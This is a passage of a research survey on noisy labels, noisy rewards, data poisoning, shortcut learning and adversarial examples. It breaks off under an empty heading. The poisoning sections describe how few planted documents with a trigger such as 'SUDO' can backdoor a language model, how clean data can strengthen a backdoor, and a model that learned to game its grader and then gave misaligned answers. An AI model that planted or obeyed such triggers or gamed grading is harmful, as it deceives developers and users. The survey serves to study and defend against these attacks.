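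Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used it on ten well-known test sets, the collections that researchers use to compare models. They showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Seven of the sets show the range:

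| Test set | Flagged labels that workers found wrong | Wrong labels in the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 75% | 10.12% |

The method was least precise on the two cleanest sets, as expected when errors are rare. Deleting every flagged label in CIFAR-10 would have removed four correct labels for each incorrect one.

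The labelling errors in the test sets were too few to change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But larger models reproduced the systematic errors more often than smaller ones, so a noisy test set can make the worse model score higher. Developers with limited time to check labels should therefore probably start with the test set.

### Noisy preferences and rewards

Developers of language models also train on judgements of quality, which can be wrong too. In preference data, each record holds a prompt, two answers and a mark for the better answer. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning four such datasets. They trained the model Llama3-8B on each cleaned version and had a reward model, which scores answers, grade the results. Higher scores are better:

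| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs where most of six reward models disagree with the mark | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the mark on those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs where GPT-4o disagrees with the mark | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse the mark on those pairs | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

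Removing suspect labels worked better than reversing them in every comparison here. If only half of the suspect labels are wrong, reversing them all corrects that half but makes the other half wrong, so removing them leaves fewer errors. In some pairs both answers are bad, so neither order is useful. The scores may slightly overstate how well the six-model vote worked, because reward models both chose the data and graded the outcome.

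In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts a problem several times, a program called a verifier checks each answer, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. Verifiers make mistakes, for instance when a test suite misses a bug. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the effect of these mistakes using J, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, the mistakes mostly slow training. If J is zero or negative, training stalls or makes the model worse, and more computing power doesn't help. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has the same J as one that accepts 60% and 10%. The stricter one is probably better, since accepting wrong answers often does more damage than rejecting correct ones.

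Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much noise is tolerable. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B on programming problems. Its score stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result with up to 20% noise in the rewards, and within about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers rose, with measurable losses at 20–30%.

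The type of error may explain part of the difference. Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh during training, so a wrong reward on one attempt could be offset on the next. A wrong reference answer produces the same wrong reward every time. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds that a wrong reference answer does most harm if the model is likely to produce it. An answer key that contains a common mistake teaches the model to make that mistake, but if the key gives 7,316 for a sum whose answer is 12, no attempt earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

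### Why 250 documents can be enough

An attacker who plants training data usually wants to teach the model one specific behaviour, which can take very few examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They built a backdoor into language models during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens, or word fragments. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

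Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, and for the two smaller sizes they also varied the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger was enough to mean the text was visibly damaged.

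The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length, and larger training sets would require more. A developer who assumes this will feel safer as the dataset grows, but the attacker needs no more documents than before and has more places to plant them.

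The theoretical noise limits are consistent with this result, because they concern a model's average error. A backdoor barely changes the average, since ordinary users almost never type the trigger. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger either, which is probably why adding more of them does little to weaken the association. Small-loss selection may not remove the planted examples, because examples that all follow one pattern can be easy to fit.

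Fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that turns a model into an assistant, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The study has important limits. Its largest model is small by current standards, and the pretraining attacks targeted two simple behaviours, producing gibberish and switching from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, but the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. Anthropic notes that attackers have trouble getting their pages into a training set.

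*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily. The forum post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a different attack, in which 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the number. A developer can't assume that a dataset is safe because the number or share of poisoned examples is low.

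### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists for other users, which the model wrote without the German instruction, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't. Longer training on the 5,000 examples alone did not have this effect.

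Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. Training favours the task, because it makes up more of the input and a smaller change to the model is enough. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. Clean lists without the name rule out the task as the cause and leave the trigger. The share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

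L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give L ≈ 0.03 on their own and L ≈ 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean ones. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

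The experiments broadly follow this pattern. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier trained on 500 digits with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The classifier misread 9.8% of patched test digits other than 7 as 7s. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, it misread 60.5%.

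A test closer to safety concerns used poisoned examples in which a model gamed its grading criteria under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same prompt. The rate was 15.7% when the poisoned examples made up a fifth of the training data and the rest was clean.

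Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small language models and did not test pretraining. Their regression model doesn't explain why one of the two, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples without clean data. In other studies, clean data weakened the poison or made no difference. Even so, a developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone and sees nothing wrong can't conclude that the batch is safe to mix with the rest of the training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) showed more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

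### What to check

Developers should set aside trusted test data before they clean anything, and use it to compare a model trained on the cleaned data with one trained on the original. If they also apply the cleaning method to the test data, it may remove the hard cases and make the model look better than it is.

Training with a verifier needs a similar outside check. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved that the information available during such training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a verifier accepts, so someone has to audit a sample of answers for correctness. In their experiments, feeding the results of partial audits back into training reduced the accepted errors and increased the correct answers.

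Trusted test data won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger, so developers also need to know who supplied each training example, when, and which person or model labelled it. A few hundred poisoned documents are too small a share of a web-sized dataset to notice, but they may stand out if they are everything one new website has published. Developers can also retrain a small model without a suspect source, keeping the rest of the data, and compare it with the original small model. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that mark where examples came from, since these could act as triggers, but they have not tested this.

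Provenance also helps narrow down the possible triggers. A name, phrase or system prompt that occurs in only one part of the data is a candidate, and developers can test the finished model on the same questions with and without it. A close guess is sometimes enough to reveal a backdoor. In the grading-script experiment, a prompt that only resembled the original produced about 10% misaligned answers, against 5% for the untrained model. But similar-looking triggers rarely activated the backdoors that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned into Llama, so a model that passes such a test may still have a backdoor with a trigger that nobody tried.

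## What earlier experience teaches a system to ignore

Clean training data doesn't prepare a system for messy input. An image classifier trained only on sharp photos may fail on a blurred one, and a review filter trained on complete text may fail when a word is missing. To prepare a system for such input, developers can deliberately damage some of the training data or collect it from more varied sources. The system then learns which things usually go together, and so which details it can do without. It can also learn coincidental links that exist only in its training data, which cause errors later.

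### Learning to repair damaged input

An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into an internal code and then rebuilds the input from the code. If the code is large enough, the network can simply copy the input, which teaches it nothing useful. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, prevented copying by damaging the input first. Their method has four steps:

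1. Pick a fixed share of the input values at random and set them to zero.
2. Compute the code from the damaged version and rebuild the whole input from it.
3. Compare the result with the undamaged original and adjust the network to reduce the difference.
4. Repeat with other examples and new random damage.

The network can fill a blank only from the values that remain, so it has to learn how the values depend on one another. Suppose a catalogue lists 100 air fryers with large baskets, 90 of them high-powered, and 100 with small baskets, 20 of them high-powered. If the power entry is blank and the network ignores basket size, its best estimate is a 55% chance of high power. If it uses basket size, it can estimate 90% for large baskets and 20% for small ones. This lowers its average loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct value, from 0.69 to 0.41. The serial number would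 not reduce the loss, so training does not teach the network to use it for this blank.

In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent et al. (2010) found that networks trained to remove noise from their input learned to detect edges in photographs and pen strokes in handwritten digits, which ordinary autoencoders did not.

Masked-word prediction applies the same idea to text. Google's language model BERT (2018) learned by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides. In "the fan is so ___ that I can't hear the television", the rest of the sentence makes "loud" much more likely than "cheap". Most chatbots instead learn to predict the next word, which also rewards them for using context.

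Vincent and colleagues describe denoising as moving unlikely inputs towards likely ones. This helps with accidental errors. If similar fryers cost about £90, a network could recognize £39 as a probable typo, but it would be just as likely to "correct" a genuine clearance price. Denoising also offers little protection against a fake review written in the style of ordinary reviews, because nothing in the text looks damaged.

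### Practising on altered copies

Data augmentation adds altered copies of labelled examples to the training data and keeps their labels. If a cat photo is still labelled "cat" after being slightly rotated, shifted or resized, the classifier learns to give those differences less weight. Developers have to know which changes leave the label correct, because turning a handwritten 6 upside down, for example, makes it a 9.

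Training a system on one kind of damaged input may not prepare it for another. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not prepare networks for other types. The paper introduces ImageNet-C, a benchmark that tests classifiers on corruptions they were not trained on. It applies 15 corruptions, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity, to photos from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

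For each corruption, the benchmark adds up a classifier's error rates at the five levels and divides the total by AlexNet's, an older network. The score is the average of the 15 ratios, so lower is better and AlexNet scores 100%. ResNet-50, a widely used network of the time, scored 76.7%. On clean photos it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so only part of its improvement carried over to damaged photos.

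Scores have improved greatly since then. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large vision model trained on unlabeled images, reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6, down from 24.1 for its predecessor. But good general scores may not carry over to specialized uses. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a language model to propose realistic corruptions for six fields, and found that the robustness of current image models varied substantially.

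ImageNet-C measures a classifier's average performance under image corruptions that do not depend on the classifier. An attacker can instead search for a small change that makes one specific classifier fail. This calls for a different defence, adversarial training.

### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

A more accurate classifier usually does better on unfamiliar images too, even if nobody has made it more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict:

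ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is a curve fitted to the scores of ordinary models. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, while another scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with those standard scores typically get 68% and 81% on the shifted test, the first model has an effective robustness of +7 percentage points and the second −5, although the second is more accurate on both tests.

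Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to improve robustness. Their shifted tests included ImageNetV2, a new set of photos collected by nearly the same procedure as the original test set. Robustness to artificial corruption was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Most of the techniques did little or nothing to improve robustness to natural shifts.

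Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. One model was trained on 300 times as much data as the standard models, yet its effective robustness was −0.23 points. Training on random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, which suggests that the gains did not come from the amount of data.

Artificial corruption is more useful for predicting which images a given classifier will get wrong. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, took photos that a classifier got right and applied 18 artificial corruptions to each. They ranked the photos by the average probability that the classifier still gave to the correct class, then checked which ones it got wrong when they were rephotographed from a screen or a print. Across 44 classifiers, the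 20% of photos with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture. When the photos were ranked by the classifier's confidence on the clean version instead, the lowest 20% contained 58% and 36%. A developer who can retest only a fifth of the images would therefore find more failures by using artificial corruptions to choose them.

### Where CLIP's robustness came from

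In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP did much better than earlier models on images from shifted distributions. It trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, learning to pick each image's caption out from others (a contrastive objective). A typical ImageNet classifier lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost 6. The improvement could have come from the captions, the objective, the amount of data or its variety.

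In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photos and trained models on the same photos with either captions or class labels. Training with captions did not increase effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues then trained a network on about 15 million varied photos from the image-sharing site Flickr, using the images alone. They then taught it the ImageNet classes, using photos whose captions contained a class name. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted tests, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone had little or no effect on robustness. They concluded that the choice of training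 data accounted for nearly all of CLIP's advantage.

Some of that advantage came from the way researchers measured it. An ImageNet classifier is trained on photos like those in the standard test, and a model trained on web images is not. The web model's standard score is therefore low for its general ability, which makes its shifted score look surprisingly good. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by predicting shifted accuracy from two standard tests, one for each kind of training data. With this correction, the average effective robustness of models trained on LAION, a large web collection, fell from 5.96 points to about zero. Varied data still raised their accuracy on many unfamiliar images, but by about as much as their scores on the two standard tests would predict. The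 correction requires access to the training data, so outsiders can't apply it fully to models whose developers keep the data private.

More recent experiments show which kinds of variety help. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on different mixtures of photos, paintings, clip art and other styles, with similar amounts of data in each. They tested the models on sketches of a fixed set of objects:

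| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photos only | 19.5% |
| Photos, plus sketches of other possible answers | 19.2% |
| Photos and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photos and four other styles, plus sketches of other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Photos and four other styles, plus sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Photos and all styles, including sketches of the test objects | 44.3% |

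Including some sketches in the training data did not always help. If they showed dogs but not cats, a model could learn that a sketch probably shows a dog. Models could learn the style from sketches of objects outside the list of possible answers, which did not encourage that mistake.

Kempf and colleagues also found that CLIP stayed more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on similarly varied data, so the training method may matter more than Fang and colleagues concluded. In robotics, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) found a clearer effect of the training objective. Its model succeeded at 69.1% of tasks under four kinds of change, including different lighting and backgrounds. A model trained on the same augmented data to imitate demonstrations did worse under all four.

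*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examines how a language model's performance on one body of text relates to its performance on others. The pretraining data determined this relationship, while model size and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect.

### Learning the wrong cue

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a cue that happened to predict the answer in training but has no lasting connection with it. Suppose analysts train a fake-review detector on 500 fake and 500 genuine reviews. They bought all the fakes in December but collected the genuine reviews throughout the year. Two cues distinguish them:

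| Cue | Fake reviews with the cue | Genuine reviews with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has many products in common with the product's other reviewers | 80% | 20% |
| The review mentions Christmas | 95% | 5% |

Shared reviewers are a fairly stable cue, because sellers hire from the same pool of writers all year. The Christmas cue only reflects when the analysts bought the fakes. If the two cues are otherwise unrelated, logistic regression arrives at the score

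s = ± ln(0.80/0.20) ± ln(0.95/0.05) = ± 1.39 ± 2.94,

with a plus if the cue is present and a minus if it is absent. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the Christmas cue settles every case. The detector is right 95% of the time on its training data, and on any test reviews that the analysts set aside from the same collection.

In July, no reviews mention Christmas, so the highest possible score is 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, which corresponds to a 17% chance that the review is fake. With a threshold of 50%, the detector misses every fake, whereas the shared-reviewer cue alone would still catch 80%. Collecting more reviews in the same way would not help, because the false link would remain. If the analysts took fake and genuine reviews from the same months, Christmas would probably be about as common in each, and its weight would be close to ln(1) = 0.

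Varied images may help vision models for a similar reason. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) suggests that training on pictures of objects against many backgrounds leads models to give the background less weight.

A model with a strong shortcut stays confident in its wrong answers, so low confidence does not reliably reveal the shortcut. In July, for example, the detector gives a fake without shared reviewers only a 1.3% chance of being fake. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) notes that many methods for detecting unfamiliar input fail for this reason. Overall accuracy can also hide the problem because, as *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out, a model can do well on average and still fail badly on particular groups. The analysts should therefore check the detector's accuracy month by month.

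Shortcuts also affect the reward models that developers use to train other models. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied reward models that grade answers about images. Some had learned to judge from the text alone, which worked only on familiar data. A training method designed to counter this raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% across six pairings of training data with unfamiliar test data.

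### Sentence patterns as a shortcut

Language models can treat the grammar of a question as evidence about its subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense but has the same sequence of parts of speech.

To test this under controlled conditions, the team took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organizations and creative works. They gave each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, its own sentence pattern and fine-tuned the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples. The sentences only stated that two things were related, so their meaning didn't give away the subject. The researchers then changed the words, the pattern or both. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, gave the expected answer this often:

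| Wording of the test prompt | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with antonyms reversed the prompt's meaning but hardly changed the model's answers. Using a grammatical pattern from another subject cut accuracy by more than half, even when the prompt kept the wording used in training. The results with random words show that the model did not rely on grammar alone. Smaller versions of the model also did much worse with the wrong pattern, so there was no sign that scale solved the problem.

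This experiment shows that models can learn such a shortcut, but not how often they do so in ordinary training, because the researchers built the link between pattern and subject into the data. Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested existing models on judging the mood of tweets. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with patterns that counted as familiar and 36% with others. OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% to 48%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both. The researchers found that the shortcut could also weaken models' refusals of harmful requests.

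These results are harder to interpret because the team could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the relevant data. They also counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some of the drop may reflect harder prompts. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the results may not apply to the newest assistants.

### How people learn to recognize advertising

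People use shortcuts to ignore advertising too. *Banner Blindness* (Benway and Lane, 1998) reports that people searching a website often missed links in large, colourful banners, even when the banners led to the information they wanted. Skipping anything that looks like a banner saves time as long as useful content looks different. This shortcut doesn't filter out advertising that looks like ordinary text, which is one reason people may not recognise promotions in an AI assistant's answers.

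*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes a more flexible kind of learning. Over a lifetime, people learn the tactics others use to persuade them, and combine this knowledge with what they know about the product and the seller. Once someone recognizes a tactic, its meaning changes for them. A shopper may at first take "only two left" as information about stock, and later as a sign that the seller wants a quick decision, though they may still buy the product for other reasons.

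Children acquire this knowledge gradually. When Robertson and Rossiter (1974) interviewed American schoolboys for *Children and Commercial Persuasion*, about half of the first-graders recognized that commercials try to persuade people, compared with 87% of third-graders and 99% of fifth-graders. The older boys also trusted commercials less. They may have become better at spotting false claims, or they may only have come to doubt all claims.

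### Better judgement or more suspicion

Researchers have to test people on true statements as well as false ones to tell whether training has improved their judgement or only made them more suspicious. Suppose a reader rejects 70% of false claims and 20% of true ones before a training course, and 85% of false claims and 37% of true ones after it. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgements, treats the reader as giving each claim a suspicion score and rejecting those above a threshold. If the scores of true and false claims follow normal distributions of equal width, their means are about 1.37 standard deviations apart both before and after the course, so the reader has lowered the threshold without getting better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

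Studies disagree on whether games that teach people to recognize misinformation improve their judgement or only make them more suspicious. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies. When the true and false items were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling them apart. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon and colleagues, 2025) pooled a larger set of experiments and found that such training improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Learned suspicion can therefore be selective, but a rise in the number of rejected falsehoods does not by itself show better judgement.

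Models can also overcorrect for misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixtures with different shares of images containing such cues. As that share rose, both models did better on misleading images, including types they had not trained on, but worse on ordinary ones. They may have learned to reject the obvious answer even when it was right.

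## Training against the worst small change to an input

Someone who knows how a classifier works, or can build a similar one, can make it fail with a much smaller change to an input than the blur or fog in ImageNet-C. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In a photo, the change can be too faint for a person to see. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter training inputs to make the model fail and then train it on the altered inputs.

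### How tiny changes add up

Suppose an online marketplace scans sellers' photos for a recalled air fryer. Each photo has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The scanner multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results to get a score, and blocks the photo if the score is above zero.

A seller who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0. If camera noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. To move the score by 1.0, random noise would typically have to change each pixel by the full range from black to white. A scanner can therefore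 work well on very noisy photos and still fail when a seller changes each pixel by 1% of that range.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that an attacker who changes each of n inputs by ε can move the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The effect of random changes grows only with √n, so the attacker's advantage over random noise increases with the number of inputs.

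A neural network doesn't have one fixed weight per pixel, but an attacker with a copy of it can calculate how much the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. These rates form the gradient of the loss, which the attacker can use in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss.

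Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial training on handwritten digits, with changes of 0.25 per pixel, which left the digits readable. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. After adversarial training, a network of the same type misclassified 17.9%. Training on random changes of the same size only lowered the error to 86.2%.

The linear argument is only part of the explanation for deep networks. It depends on a network's response being nearly straight around each image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the response bends more along the attack direction than along a random one.

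### The training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most ε to each colour value. The inner maximum is the loss after the worst permitted change, and the developers look for parameters that minimise its average.

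Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with several small gradient steps, a method called projected gradient descent. Their training loop for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, ran as follows, with colour values from 0 to 255:

1. Take a batch of labelled photos and move each one to a random point within the permitted range.
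2. Calculate the gradient and shift every colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, move it back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each photo has had seven shifts.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered photos, keeping their original labels.
6. Go on to the next batch and compute new alterations, because the network has changed.

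The resulting network classified 87.3% of ordinary test photos correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step attack with the same limit of 8. The same architecture with ordinary training scored 95.2% on ordinary photos. The attack used in training had to be strong, because networks trained on single fast-gradient steps learned to handle those steps but had no resistance to the multi-step attack. The network also had to be large, because small networks trained on the strong attack gave every photo the same class.

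To check whether the multi-step attack came close to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar. This suggests that attackers who rely on gradients, at least, are unlikely to find a much worse change, though one could still exist. Other defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

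### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks that classify ordinary photos well are easy to fool partly because they learn faint patterns that people don't notice. These patterns help to classify new photos, but a small change to the photo can reverse them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature f as useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, where the label y is +1 or −1. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive after the worst permitted change to each image. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

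In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on photos that all appeared to have the wrong label. They altered each CIFAR-10 training photo slightly so that an ordinary network put it in the next class on a fixed list, for example turning "dog" into "frog", and then gave the photo the new label. To a person, the dog still looked like a dog. A new network trained only on these photos still classified 43.7% of ordinary test photos correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that had learned from the visible objects would have called dogs "frogs". When the team chose the new classes at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photos of the new class.

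Fragile features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar photos probably learn many of the same faint patterns, so a seller could test altered photos on a home-made scanner before trying them on the real one.

Goh (2019) found another way for a network to learn from the photos with random labels in *Robust Feature Leakage*. The attack also slightly strengthens visible features of the new class, and a network can learn from these because no other visible pattern predicts a random label. This accounted for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in one dataset. It doesn't explain the result with the fixed list, where the visible features consistently point to the wrong class.

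In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. He designed an attack that pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others on the right one. It fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. It fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas the usual attack fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with examples from his attack, the new network classified just 2.5% of ordinary photos correctly.

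Such quirks can come from label noise. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. Some classifiers for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But once the network had memorized the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust classifier, so early stopping can protect against some attacks as well as labelling errors.

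In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs. Their original point was that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but fragile features would remain.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found both types in practice. They compared a network with four copies trained from different random starting points, and counted an alteration as a bug if it hardly affected the copies. Very small alterations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly changed features that all the networks used. Slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring an image removed the effect of about 86% of the alterations designed to fool only one network, but about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples were still assigned the attacker's class. Making such changes to photos before classifying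 them would mainly stop the bugs.

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as generally useful as natural ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, and an attacker can activate many of them slightly so that their effects add up. Gorton and Lewis controlled robustness in toy models by changing the amount of superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the evidence for such explanations ranges from results in simple models to indirect measurements in trained networks.

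### What adversarial training costs

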